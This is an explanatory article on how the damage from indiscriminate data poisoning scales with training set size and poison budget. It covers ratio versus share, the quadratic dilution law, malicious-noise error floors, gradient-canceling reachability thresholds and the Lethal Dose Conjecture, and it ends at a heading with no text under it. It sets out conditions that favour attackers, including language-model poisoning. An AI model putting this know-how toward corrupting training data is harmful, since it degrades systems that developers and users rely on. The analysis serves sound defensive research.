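# How the damage from indiscriminate data poisoning scales with training set size and poison budget

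## What counts as damage, and how is the poison budget measured?

Indiscriminate data poisoning is an attack that corrupts part of a model's training data to make the model perform worse overall. Image classifiers, spam filters and language models learn from data that their developers did not write. Much of it comes from the public web, where an attacker can plant material for developers to collect. The damage depends on the amounts of both poisoned and clean data. Papers report these amounts in different ways. For example, when a training set contains equal amounts of each, the poison budget can be reported as 100% of the clean data or 50% of the whole training set.

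### How a model learns and how researchers score it

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. In the simplest case, each example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with the correct answer, called its label. The developer splits the examples into a training set, from which the model learns, and a test set. The developer keeps the test set out of the whole training process because a model could score well on its training examples just by memorising them. *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) emphasises this rule. Test accuracy is the percentage of test examples that the trained model labels correctly.

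Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss, not to raise accuracy directly. The loss is small when the model is confident in the right answer and large when it is confident in a wrong one. The gradient gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the usual training procedure, gradient descent, which averages the gradient over a small batch of examples, multiplies it by a small positive number, subtracts the result from the parameters and repeats. Training settles roughly where the average gradient is zero and no small change to the parameters lowers the loss further. A poisoned example affects the model because its gradient enters the average in the same way as a clean example's.

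The usual measure of damage to a classifier is the drop in its test accuracy. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, train a model on clean data, retrain it from scratch with the poison included, and subtract the second accuracy from the first, using a clean test set both times. A fall from 95% to 90% is a drop of 5 percentage points, but it doubles the number of mistakes.

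A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and for these models researchers mostly use excess loss, the rise in average loss on clean test text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, report the relative rise in perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss:

relative rise in perplexity = exp(excess loss) − 1

When the damage is small, excess loss nearly equals the fractional rise in perplexity. An excess loss of 0.05, for example, is a perplexity rise of about 5.1%. Excess loss can't be converted into an accuracy drop in this way, because a classifier can become less confident in its correct answers, which raises its loss, without changing any of its answers.

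Two other attacks are also called data poisoning but do a different kind of harm. A targeted attack makes the model fail on specific test examples the attacker chose beforehand, without significantly reducing overall performance (*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, 2025). A backdoor attack trains the model to misbehave whenever an input carries a trigger, such as a white square in the corner of an image. The backdoor can work almost every time with close to no drop in accuracy on clean inputs.

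### Adding examples and altering them

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, counts both inserting and modifying training samples as data poisoning. The two have quite different implications for scaling, because an attacker who modifies a sample also removes a clean one.

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, give a small example of poisoning by altering existing data. They took 8,000 training images and replaced the labels of a random 5%, 10% or 20% with wrong ones, a method known as label flipping. At 20%, the model learns from 1,600 mislabelled images and 6,400 correct ones, whereas adding 1,600 mislabelled images would have kept all 8,000 correct ones. Their baseline is a model trained on all 8,000 clean images, so each accuracy drop combines the effect of the wrong labels with the effect of having less clean data. Training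 another model on only the 6,400 correct images would separate the two effects. Losing clean data probably has little effect when a fifth of the set is lost, but a large one when most of it is.

Adding examples and altering existing ones also require different access. An attacker can sometimes add examples just by publishing them where a developer will collect them. To alter existing ones, the attacker must get into the developer's database, which Lu and colleagues consider less realistic. Altering everything does make sense in one setting, where people who publish their own data sometimes perturb all of it so that nobody can usefully train on it ("unlearnable examples"). But results from that setting are weak evidence of what a stranger who controls a small part of a large collection could do. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) raises the same objection to an indiscriminate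 attack that works only if the attacker controls the entire training set.

Some experiments add poison to the dataset but still displace clean data in the training run. Halder and colleagues keep every clean document and insert poisoned text among them, but they train the poisoned model and its clean counterpart on the same number of tokens. Their model with 774 million parameters has a budget of 16.5 billion tokens. If a tenth of those tokens are poison, the poisoned model trains on about 14.9 billion clean tokens, while the clean model trains on 16.5 billion.

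### Count, ratio and share

Four quantities describe the budget:

- The clean set size, N, is the number of uncorrupted training examples.
- The poison count, m, is the number of poisoned examples.
- The poison ratio, ε_d, is m divided by N.
- The poison share, λ, is m divided by N + m, the part of the final training set that is poison.

Dividing the top and bottom of the last fraction by N gives the conversion that Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, use:

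λ = ε_d / (1 + ε_d)

The inverse is ε_d = λ / (1 − λ). With 35,000 clean images, the figures common in the literature work out as follows.

| Poison ratio ε_d | Poison count m | Final training set | Poison share λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1,050 | 36,050 | 2.9% |
| 10% | 3,500 | 38,500 | 9.1% |
| 100% | 35,000 | 70,000 | 50% |

A poison budget of 3% means nearly the same thing whether it is the ratio of poisoned to clean examples or the poisoned share of the whole training set. At 100%, the ratio means that half the training set is poisoned, while the share means that all of it is. The ratio has no upper limit, but the share stays below 100% as long as the attacker only adds examples and some clean data remains.

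Papers use inconsistent names for the ratio and the share. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (2024) calls the ratio the "poisoning fraction". Halder and colleagues write ε for the share, and their appendix gives the same conversion as above. The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) grades attacks by the percentage of the training set, counting up to 10% as small and up to 30% as medium. Khan and Abusaqer's 20% is also a share, since the flipped images stay inside the original 8,000. The matching ratio is 1,600 to 6,400, or 25%.

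Both ratio and share have a direct meaning in training. Write g_clean for the average gradient over the clean examples and g_poison for the average over the poisoned ones. On the mixed training set the average gradient is

(1 − λ) · g_clean + λ · g_poison

so the share is the weight that poison carries in the average. An attacker who wants training to stop at some particular bad set of parameters needs this sum to be zero there. Dividing by 1 − λ turns the condition into g_clean + ε_d · g_poison = 0, and the ratio appears as the weight of poison relative to clean data.

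Neither number shows how many examples the attacker had to produce. The 35,000 images in the table come from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Lu and colleagues in 2022 used 70% of its 50,000 training images for training and kept the rest for validation. Their default ratio of 3% therefore means 1,050 poisoned images. If the clean set had one million images, the same 1,050 would give a ratio of about 0.1%, and the attacker would need 30,000 to keep the ratio at 3%.

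### Three experiments that look alike

With two quantities to vary, N and m, there are three natural ways to study scale.

| What the researcher does | Clean set size N | Poison count m | Poison ratio ε_d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds poison to the same clean data | 35,000 | 1,050 → 35,000 | 3% → 100% |
| Grows the data at a fixed ratio | 35,000 → 1,000,000 | 1,050 → 30,000 | 3% |
| Grows the data at a fixed count | 35,000 → 1,000,000 | 1,050 | 3% → 0.1% |

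Adding different amounts of poison to the same clean data measures how the damage to one particular victim changes with the budget. Most published curves do this, including Lu and colleagues' 2023 comparison at ratios of 3%, 10% and 100%. Such a curve can show diminishing returns, where each further batch of poison lowers the model's accuracy by less than the one before.

Increasing the clean and poisoned data at a fixed ratio tests whether larger training sets are harder to poison even when the attacker's share stays the same. This matches the fixed-fraction threat model, which assumes that the attacker controls the same fraction of the data whatever its size. That assumption would fit an attacker whose output grows along with the pool from which the developer collects data.

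Adding clean training data while keeping the number of poisoned examples fixed tests whether a developer can dilute the poison. This matches the fixed-count threat model, which assumes the attacker can insert at most a set number of examples.

Adding poison to a fixed training set and adding clean data to a fixed amount of poison both change the ratio. However, a curve of damage against ratio at 35,000 images predicts what 1,050 poisoned images would do in a million only if damage depends on the ratio alone. If it did, growing the data at a fixed ratio would leave the damage unchanged, which needs to be tested. In the one such comparison that Lu and colleagues made in 2022, two older attacks on small digit classifiers became less effective at a constant 3% as the training set grew.

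The same poison ratio probably causes different accuracy drops at different training set sizes. A ratio of 0.1% can mean 35 poisoned images among 35,000 or 1,000 among a million, and an attacker with 1,000 can spread them over many more kinds of input. A model trained on a million clean images also normally starts from a higher accuracy, and the drop is measured from that starting point.

A result at a fixed ratio also does not determine what happens at a fixed count. If poisoning 3% of the training set did the same damage at 35,000 images and at a million, the attacker would have used nearly 29 times as much poison at the larger size, and an attacker limited to 1,050 poisoned images might do almost nothing there. As long as extra poison never helps the victim, a fixed count cannot do more damage at the larger size than a fixed ratio, because the attacker has fewer poisoned examples against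 the same clean data. An attack that weakens at a fixed ratio therefore weakens at least as much at a fixed count, but the fixed-ratio experiment does not measure how much more.

The same problem arises when comparing percentages across papers. Lu and colleagues' 2022 survey of earlier attacks includes one tested on a training set of 100 images at ratios up to 9%, or at most nine poisoned images, and others tested at 3% of 60,000, or 1,800 poisoned images. Ranking these attacks by ratio would ignore a 600-fold difference in training set size.

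### What the attacker knows

An accuracy drop also depends on how much the attacker knows about the victim. Lu and colleagues in 2022 distinguished three levels for indiscriminate attacks:

- Perfect knowledge covers the training data, the test data, the model and the training procedure.
- Training-only knowledge leaves out the test data.
- Training-data-only knowledge leaves out the model and the procedure as well. Simple label flipping needs no more than this.

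Security researchers more often speak of white-box attacks (full knowledge of the system), black-box attacks (little or none) and grey-box attacks (anything in between). Both NIST and the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) use these categories.

The stronger attacks require knowledge of the clean data, the type of model and the training recipe, because without it the attacker can only guess what model the victim's training will produce. The attacker simulates training on the clean and poisoned data together, measures the resulting model's loss on held-out examples, and adjusts the poisoned examples to raise that loss. Each adjustment changes the model that training would produce, so the attacker must repeat the simulation many times.

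Lu and colleagues tested how well poison works when the attacker guesses the wrong model, using the usual 3% budget on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Poison built against logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, lowered that classifier's accuracy by 2.79 points. The same poison lowered the accuracy of a small neural network by 0.12 points and that of a convolutional network, a type designed for images, by 0.27. Poison built against the small neural network also did poorly on the other two models. But poison built against the convolutional network worked on all three, and it hurt logistic regression slightly more (3.22 points) than the poison made for it. So not knowing the model usually weakens an attack, though an attacker who picks a good stand-in may lose nothing. These tests changed only the attacker's guess about the model. Someone who plants images on the web and waits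 will often not know the rest of the training set either, or even its size, and so can choose m but not ε_d.

Published accuracy drops therefore tend to favour the attacker. NIST defends granting the attacker strong knowledge as a way to test a system against the worst case and see whether a defence holds up. Most headline figures also come from victims who do not filter their data. These figures are still not upper limits, because finding the best possible poison is computationally hard and existing methods solve the problem imperfectly. In 2023, Lu and colleagues got considerably larger drops than with their own earlier attack at the same 3% budget by changing only how they constructed the poisoned examples.

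## Why would more clean data dilute poison?

According to the dilution argument, a fixed number of poisoned examples matters less as the clean data grows, partly because the poison's weight λ shrinks as N rises. A short calculation shows that, under certain conditions, the excess loss shrinks with the square of λ, so ten times as much clean data cuts the damage roughly a hundredfold.

### From mixed data to a quadratic law

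Training on the mixed data minimises

L(θ) = (1 − λ) · L_clean(θ) + λ · L_poison(θ)

where θ stands for the model's parameters, and L_clean and L_poison are the average losses on the clean and poisoned examples. Let θ₀ be the parameters that training would reach on the clean data alone. The clean gradient is zero at θ₀, but the poison gradient usually isn't. The parameters therefore move away from θ₀ until the two gradients cancel.

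How far they move depends on the curvature of the clean loss. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the clean loss at θ₀, and after a small move δ the clean gradient is about Hδ. Write g for the poison gradient minus the clean gradient at θ₀. Since the clean gradient is zero there, g is simply the poison gradient. To first order in λ, the gradients cancel when Hδ + λg = 0, which gives

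δ ≈ −λH⁻¹g

Doubling the poisoned share of the training set doubles how far the parameters move. They also move farther in directions where the clean loss is nearly flat, because the clean gradient grows slowly there and the parameters must shift more before it balances the poison gradient.

If the test loss is also at its lowest at θ₀, it has no slope there, and a small move raises it in proportion to the square of the distance. With G for the curvature of the test loss,

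excess loss ≈ ½ δᵀGδ ≈ ½λ² gᵀH⁻¹GH⁻¹g

If the training and test losses have the same curvature, this simplifies to ½λ² gᵀH⁻¹g.

The formula for the parameter shift comes from robust statistics, which studies how estimates respond to bad data. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, used it to estimate how a trained model would change if one training example counted for more or were missing. Halder and colleagues prove the quadratic law for poison and name it the "analyticity barrier". Their theorem requires the following:

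- The poison comes from one distribution, which stays the same as λ changes.
- The clean and poison losses are analytic near θ₀, meaning that a power series describes each of them exactly.
- The clean loss has zero gradient at θ₀ and curves upward in every direction.
- The test loss is analytic, has zero gradient at θ₀ and curves upward in every direction.
- λ is small enough.

Under these conditions, the excess loss is a power series in λ with only whole-number powers. The constant term is zero because no poison means no damage, and the linear term is zero because the test loss is flat at θ₀. The leading term is therefore λ², unless the poison gradient is zero. Halder and colleagues wanted to explain language models whose damage grew with a fractional power of λ, so the theorem implies that at least one condition fails for those models.

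### Poison compared with ordinary estimation error

If a training set has 1,500 poisoned examples and 50,000 clean ones, the poisoned share is 1,500/51,500, or 2.9%. With 5 million clean examples, the share drops to 0.03%. The share and the predicted parameter shift both fall about 97-fold, and the predicted excess loss falls about 9,400-fold.

A model with one parameter shows how this compares with the error that any model makes from limited data. Suppose the model estimates the average of a list of numbers, and its loss is half the squared distance between the estimate and a number. The clean numbers have a true average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and every poisoned number is 1. Then H = 1 and g = −1, so the formula gives a shift of λ and an excess loss of ½λ², both of which are exact here. Even without poison, the average of N clean numbers misses the true average by about 1/√N,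 which adds 1/(2N) to the loss on average.

| Setting | N | m | Loss from poison (millionths) | Loss from limited data (millionths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50,000 | 1,500 | 424 | 10 |
| More data, fixed count | 5,000,000 | 1,500 | 0.045 | 0.1 |
| More data, fixed share | 5,000,000 | 150,000 | 424 | 0.1 |

When the number of poisoned examples, m, is fixed, the loss from poison falls as 1/N² as the training set size N grows, while the loss from limited data falls as 1/N. The loss from poison starts at 42 times the loss from limited data, equals it near N = m², or 2.25 million, and ends at less than half of it. When poison is a fixed share of the training set, the loss from poison stays at 424 millionths however much data the developer collects. At 5 million examples, that is over 4,000 times the loss from limited data.

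The same two terms appear in a more general setting, Huber's contamination model, where each example has probability λ of coming from an arbitrary distribution. *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (Chen, Gao and Ren, 2015) measures error by the squared distance between the estimated and true distributions. It shows that the best guarantee any method can give is, up to a constant factor, the larger of the clean-data error and λ². For estimating the mean of k-dimensional normal data, *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex* (2019) gives the best achievable error as √(k/n) + λ, where n is the size of the whole sample. Squaring the two terms gives k/n and λ², which match the last two columns of the table. These results describe the best possible method, but ordinary training can do much worse.

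Chen and colleagues also calculated how many outliers a method can tolerate before its error exceeds the clean-data rate. For estimating a probability density, the number grows as n^((β+1)/(2β+1)), where β measures how smooth the density is. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 29,000 outliers in a sample of 5 million when β = 1. For very smooth densities it approaches √n, or about 2,200. In the averaging example, √n is also the number of outliers at which the two errors are equal.

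For more flexible models, error on clean data falls more slowly than 1/N. *Robust Nonparametric Regression under Huber's ε-contamination Model* (2018) covers fitting a curve of unknown shape to data with d input variables, and there the two terms are n^(−2β/(2β+d)) and λ². With β = 1 and eight input variables, a hundred times as much data cuts the first term only 2.5-fold. Because that term shrinks so slowly, the error from a fixed count of poison becomes a negligible part of the total quite early as the training set grows.

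### Which assumptions hold for deep networks?

**Bounded gradients.** The excess loss grows with the square of g, so an attacker could make up for a small share of poisoned data with a large gradient. If the poisoned numbers in the averaging example were 1,000 instead of 1, the excess loss would be a million times larger. Least-squares regression has the same weakness. In logistic regression, an example's gradient is its input multiplied by a factor between −1 and 1 (Koh and Liang give the formula), so the gradient is bounded whenever the inputs are, as pixel values are.

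Deep networks have no such limit in general, but developers often impose one by clipping, which scales down any gradient above a set size. Halder and colleagues clipped gradients in their language model runs. Clipping normally applies to the average gradient over a batch, so it limits the size of each training step, but poisoned examples can still affect the step's direction.

The poison may not stay the same as N grows, because an attacker who knows the size of the clean set can design the poison for it. Without a limit on gradients, this can defeat dilution completely. In the averaging example, 1,500 poisoned numbers equal to 97 shift the average of 5 million clean numbers about as far as 1,500 poisoned numbers equal to 1 shift the average of 50,000. With a limit on gradients and a minimum curvature, redesigning the poison can raise the constant in front of λ² only up to some maximum, so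 the rate stays quadratic.

How the damage scales also depends on how researchers measure error. Chen and colleagues' λ² applies to error over a whole density. For a density's value at a single point, *Density Estimation with Contaminated Data* (2017) gives a worst-case squared error that grows as λ^(2β/(β+1)) once contamination dominates. With β = 1 that is λ, so a 97-fold smaller share means 97-fold less damage instead of 9,400-fold. The attacker can probably do more damage under this measure by concentrating all the poison around that one point. This is closer to a targeted attack than to an indiscriminate one, but it shows that damage does not always scale with the square of the poison share.

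The influence formula assumes **a unique optimum**, a single point where the loss is lowest. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) states the same requirement. Deep networks don't meet it, because their loss has many low points and developers often stop training before reaching any of them. Koh and Liang point out that H can then have negative eigenvalues, meaning that the loss curves downward in some directions. Halder and colleagues' theorem also covers only solutions close to θ₀, so it doesn't rule out the possibility that a little poison sends training to a different solution.

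Where the optimum is unique, the first-order formula does fairly well. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested it with logistic regression on five datasets. For each dataset, they compared the predicted effects of removing 1,700 groups, containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples, with the actual effects after retraining. The rank correlation was between 0.89 and 0.99, so the formula nearly always identified which groups mattered most, but it usually underestimated the size of the effect.

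The underestimate may not apply to poison that an attacker adds, because removing examples leaves fewer to constrain the parameters, whereas adding examples usually constrains them more. Koh and colleagues also derived an error bound for a closely related approximation, which grows with the square of the largest gradient and shrinks with the cube of the smallest curvature. If curvature grows in proportion to the data, the bound for a group of fixed size falls as 1/n², so the approximation should improve as the poison becomes more dilute.

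If training stops early or data is limited, the test loss usually still has a slope at the clean solution. Halder and colleagues show that this slope adds a term proportional to λ, which outweighs the λ² term when λ is small. If the slope stayed the same as the data grew, going from 50,000 to 5 million clean examples would cut this part of the damage by a factor of 97, about as fast as ordinary estimation error falls. But if limited data causes the slope, it probably shrinks as the data grows. The linear term can also be negative, in which case a small amount of poison would slightly improve the model.

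Clean data dilutes poison only where there is enough of it, and a large clean set can still contain very little about a particular subject. Suppose the averaging model keeps a separate average for each of many categories, and the attacker puts all 1,500 poisoned numbers into a category with 1,500 clean ones. Half of that category is then poison, so its average moves by 0.5 and its excess loss is 0.125. With 5 million clean examples overall, the category accounts for 0.03% of test examples, so the average excess loss over the whole test set is about 37.5 millionths. That is still over 800 times as much as the same poison would cause if the attacker spread it evenly.

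If this category grows in proportion to the rest of the data, the quadratic law applies again. But if the attacker can always find another category of about 1,500 examples, the damage falls only as 1/N. This is possible in collections with many rare subjects, provided the attacker knows which subjects have few clean examples.

In a deep network, thin data produces directions with almost no curvature. Halder and colleagues measured the curvature of a language model with 168 million parameters after 3 billion tokens of training. They estimated that the fraction of directions with curvature below a small value x is roughly proportional to x^0.33. If x were a thousand times smaller, about a tenth as many directions would still fall below it. This is one model at one point in training, but it suggests that H⁻¹ can be enormous in many directions. A limited training run restricts the harm because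 the parameters don't have time to move far in nearly flat directions. Longer training gives poison more time to have an effect there. Halder and colleagues explain exponents below 2 by combining this effect with heavy-tailed data.

The theorem covers loss and perplexity, not accuracy, which can fall in proportion to λ even when excess loss is proportional to λ². A small parameter shift changes each test example's score roughly in proportion to λ, but it changes the model's answer only for examples already near the decision boundary. Some of those changes create mistakes and others correct them. The two cancel to first order only if no nearby parameters would give higher accuracy, and training doesn't ensure this because it minimises loss.

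Small accuracy drops are also hard to measure. If a drop of 1 percentage point shrank 97-fold, it would be about 0.01 points, or one image in a test set of 10,000.

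## What does theory say when the poisoned share stays fixed?

When the poisoned share stays fixed, whether more data repairs the damage depends on how the bad examples are chosen. More data can overcome "benign" noise, which affects every example in the same way, but "adversarial" noise, which an opponent chooses, can leave an error that no amount of data removes. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) explains how learning theorists distinguish the two.

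### Random label flips

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) introduced the standard benign model, random classification noise. Each label in a two-class problem flips independently with probability η, which must be below 50%. At 50%, the labels would carry no information.

Take a candidate rule that is wrong on a fraction d of inputs. It disagrees with a noisy label when the rule is wrong and the label is right, or when the rule is right and the label has flipped. Its disagreement rate is therefore

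d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η)

The correct rule has d = 0 and disagrees at rate η, so it still has the fewest expected disagreements. The noise only narrows the gap between the two rules' disagreement rates, from d to d(1 − 2η). Telling apart two rates that differ by s takes roughly 1/s² examples, so the developer needs about 1/(1 − 2η)² times as much data. Equivalently, N noisy examples are about as useful as N(1 − 2η)² clean ones, which is the effective sample size. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, derive the same formula for training losses that correct for the noise.

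| Flip rate η | Effective share of the sample | Noisy data needed to match N clean examples |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 1.23 N |
| 10% | 64% | 1.56 N |
| 20% | 36% | 2.78 N |
| 40% | 4% | 25 N |

At η = 10%, a training set of 50,000 examples is worth about 32,000 clean ones. Deleting the mislabelled tenth would leave 45,000, so keeping the wrong labels does more harm than losing those examples would. About 78,000 examples at the same flip rate would be worth 50,000 clean ones. The damage fades as the data grows, even though the poisoned share stays fixed, because a model trained on 32 million clean examples is hardly worse than one trained on 50 million.

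This applies to accuracy more than to loss. Suppose a flexible classifier trains on labels of which 10% are flipped, with no correction for the noise. With unlimited data, it assigns a probability of 90% to the right answer instead of nearly 100%. It still answers correctly, but its loss on clean test data stays at about 0.105 (−ln 0.9) per example.

The computer scientist Michael Kearns later proved that random flips rarely make learning intractable either. If an algorithm can efficiently learn a kind of rule using only estimated frequencies, not individual examples, then an efficient algorithm can also learn it from randomly mislabelled data. These results assume that the flips are independent of the inputs, which is false when an attacker always mislabels the same kind of input.

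### Malicious noise leaves a floor

In the malicious noise model, each training example is clean with probability 1 − λ. Otherwise, an adversary who knows the true rule, the data distribution and the current state of the learning algorithm can supply any example. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that no algorithm can guarantee an error of λ/(1 − λ) or less, even with unlimited computing power and any number of examples. That expression is the poison ratio ε_d, so when the ratio is 3%, no algorithm can guarantee an error of 3% or less.

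The proof constructs two situations that call for different rules but produce the same training data. Here is their construction as a spam filter with λ = 10%. Most messages are obvious, but there are two uncertain kinds, invoices and newsletters. In world A, invoices are spam and newsletters are legitimate. In world B it is the other way round. Out of every 1,000 messages with the label "spam", 100 are poison:

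| | Genuine spam | Poison with the label "spam" | All messages with that label |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 800 obvious, 100 invoices | 100 newsletters | 800 obvious, 100 invoices, 100 newsletters |
| World B | 800 obvious, 100 newsletters | 100 invoices | 800 obvious, 100 invoices, 100 newsletters |

The adversary does the same with the label "legitimate", so both worlds again look alike and the learner can only guess. If it blocks invoices and lets newsletters through, it makes no mistakes in world A. In world B, it misses 100 of every 900 spam messages and blocks 100 of every 900 legitimate ones, an error of 11.1% (0.1/0.9) on each class. If it blocks both kinds, all its mistakes are on legitimate messages, but the error on those is still 11.1%. Kearns and Li require a low error on each class separately, so this also fails, though the overall error would be only 5.6% if the classes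 were equally common.

With ten times as much data, every count in the table is ten times larger, and the two worlds still match exactly. Random flips can't produce this match at any η below 50%, because they leave most invoices with their correct label, whereas here exactly half keep it.

Kearns and Li also show that a learner can get fairly close to this floor. If it chooses from a finite set of rules and has enough data, picking the rule that disagrees with the fewest training examples can achieve any target error above 4λ. With a poison share of 1%, the lowest error that can be guaranteed is therefore between about 1% and 4%. This error grows roughly in proportion to the share, unlike the loss in the quadratic law, which applies to poison from one fixed distribution.

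The floor is for the worst-case data distribution, which must contain uncertain kinds of input that are just common enough for the poison to match them. Mahloujifar (2018) calls such distributions "pathological". If every message were obviously spam or obviously legitimate, the same 10% of poison might not affect a sensible learner. But a smaller share of poison needs only smaller uncertain groups, and large datasets probably contain many of these.

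### Guarantees from robust statistics

The size of the floor also depends on what the developer can assume about the clean data. Suppose the developer is estimating an average and knows only that the clean numbers have a standard deviation of at most σ and that up to 1% of the data may be poison. Of the numbers in the data, 99% are 0 and 1% are 10σ. The true average is 0 if the large numbers are poison and 0.1σ if they are genuine, in which case the standard deviation is still just under σ. Any estimate must miss one of these averages by at least 0.05σ.

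For a general share λ, the same argument gives a lower bound of ½σ√λ on the error, and good robust methods come within a constant factor of it. The ordinary average, whose gradients are unbounded, has no such guarantee.

If the developer knows that the clean numbers are normally distributed, the best guarantee improves to about λσ. A clean value would almost never fall 10σ from the mean, so the developer can discard any number that far out, which limits the poison to plausible values. Cutting the poison share from 4% to 1% then divides the worst-case error by four, instead of by two as under the weaker assumption.

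Neither floor depends on the amount of data. In the earlier formula for k-dimensional normal data, √(k/n) + λ, the two terms are equal at n = k/λ². For 100 dimensions and a 1% poisoned share, that is one million examples. Beyond that point, more data at the same poisoned share can at most halve the error.

### A threshold for reaching a particular bad model

These floors apply to the best possible learner. Lu and colleagues asked in 2023 what an attacker can do to ordinary training. The attacker picks target parameters w, the weights of some bad model, and looks for poison that makes training stop there. With g(μ) and g(ν) for the average clean and poison gradients at w, the condition is again

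g(μ) + ε_d · g(ν) = 0

Lu and colleagues call w "poisoning reachable" if some set of poison satisfies this equation.

For logistic regression with two classes, a limit on ε_d follows in a few steps. Write the label y as +1 or −1 and let t = y · wᵀx. This is the margin, which is positive when the target model classifies the example correctly. The loss is log(1 + e^(−t)) and its gradient is −yx/(1 + e^t). The inner product of w with that gradient is

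−t / (1 + e^t)

A bad target gets many clean examples confidently wrong. Their margins are negative, so ⟨w, g(μ)⟩, the inner product with the average clean gradient, is usually positive. To cancel it, the poison must contribute negative values. But t/(1 + e^t) never exceeds about 0.28, which it reaches at t ≈ 1.28. At smaller margins the factor t is small, and at larger ones the model already fits the example so well that its gradient nearly vanishes. Enlarging the input doesn't help, because that raises t as well. Each poisoned example can therefore contribute at most 0.28 towards cancelling the clean gradient, which requires

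ε_d ≥ τ = max(⟨w, g(μ)⟩ / 0.28, 0)

No poison set can make w a stationary point of training when the poison ratio is below τ. Above τ, such a set exists as long as inputs can take any value. Lu and colleagues checked this on a toy dataset of four clusters with 50 points each, using target models that misclassified every point. Their attack, gradient canceling, reduced logistic regression's accuracy from 100% to zero only once the ratio reached τ.

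The threshold varies enormously between targets that are equally inaccurate. Suppose a target misclassifies every clean example with the same margin:

| Margin on each clean example | ⟨w, g(μ)⟩ | τ |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.76 | 6.3 |
| −0.5 | 0.31 | 1.1 |
| −0.01 | 0.005 | 0.018 |

The last model is always wrong, but its scores for the two answers are nearly equal, and the formula implies that an attacker can produce it at a ratio of 1.8%. However, the most effective poison needs a margin of 1.28, so its inputs would have to extend about 128 times as far along w as the clean ones, which pixel values don't allow. When inputs are bounded, the attacker still needs a ratio of at least τ, but may need a much higher one.

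Because g(μ) is an average, adding clean data from the same source leaves it, and therefore τ, almost unchanged. The required number of poisoned examples, τN, then grows in proportion to the clean set. For one target on ResNet-18, a common image network, Lu and colleagues calculated τ = 1.29. At that ratio, a set of 35,000 clean CIFAR-10 images requires about 45,000 poisoned ones, and a million clean images would require 1.29 million.

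The figure of 45,000 comes from the two-class formula, but CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so it isn't a proven minimum. Lu and colleagues prove a ten-class bound about a quarter as large, roughly 11,000 images, but they found that the two-class value predicted their results better. For neural networks, the condition is necessary but not sufficient, so exceeding τ doesn't ensure success.

A victim can still be harmed when the poison ratio is below τ. The attacker's target weights are then out of reach, but training may stop at others that are nearly as bad. Against ResNet-18, gradient canceling did more than half the damage the target weights would do, at a ratio of 3%.

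Least-squares regression has no such threshold when inputs and labels are unbounded. Its gradient is (wᵀx − y)x, whose inner product with w is t(t − y), where t now stands for the prediction wᵀx. The attacker can make this product as negative as necessary by choosing a large enough y, so every target is reachable at any positive ratio. Larger values can also offset dilution, as they did in the averaging example. Restricting the values of inputs and labels can bring the threshold back.

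### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

The harder a task is to learn, the less poison even the best possible defence may be able to tolerate. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, consider a single test input. Let n be the smallest number of random clean examples from which some learning method gets that input right with a fixed probability, such as 90%. They conjecture that in a training set of size N, no defence can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned examples, up to a constant factor. This would cap the tolerable share at about 1/n, whatever the size of the training set. If n is 1,000, the limit is around 50 poisoned examples in 50,000 and around 1,000 in a million.

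A simple defence can tolerate this much poisoning. The developer splits 50,000 examples into 50 groups of 1,000, trains a model on each group and lets the models vote. If each model is right with probability 90%, about 45 vote correctly. A poisoned example can spoil only the model trained on its group, so in a two-class task the attacker needs about 20 poisoned examples to tie the vote. An existing defence, Deep Partition Aggregation, uses this idea. The conjecture is that no defence can do better by more than a constant factor.

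Wang and colleagues prove it for three kinds of task:

- Inputs fall into k obvious clusters, and the learner only has to find out which label belongs to which cluster. This takes about k clean examples, and poisoning a share of about 1/k defeats any defence.
- The labels of different inputs are unrelated, so the learner has to memorise them. With M possible inputs, it needs about M examples, and a share of about 1/M is enough to defeat it.
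- Each class is a normal distribution that spreads equally in all directions.

For other tasks they give a more general argument that again compares two worlds. Let δ be the total variation distance between two data distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Telling the distributions apart takes at least about 1/δ clean examples. An adversary who alters δN examples on average can make data from one look exactly like data from the other. If n is close to 1/δ, then δN is close to the conjectured N/n.

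But n can be much larger than 1/δ. For example, a fair coin and one that lands heads 51% of the time differ by δ = 0.01, but telling them apart takes on the order of 10,000 tosses, not 1/δ = 100. Making one look like the other requires changing about 1% of the tosses, whereas N/n would be 0.01%. The general argument therefore supports the conjecture but doesn't prove it.

If the conjecture holds, an attacker with a fixed share λ can break the prediction for any input that takes more than about 1/λ clean examples to learn, however large the training set is. At 0.1%, that threshold is about 1,000 examples. But an indiscriminate attacker has to break many predictions at once, and the conjecture doesn't establish whether the same budget is enough to break them all. It also assumes an adversary who knows the clean distribution and can remove clean examples as well as insert poison.

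Wang and colleagues cite an earlier result that a defence exists whenever the number of poisoned examples grows more slowly than the training set, which covers a fixed number of poisoned examples but not a fixed share.

### Why some data resist even the best attack

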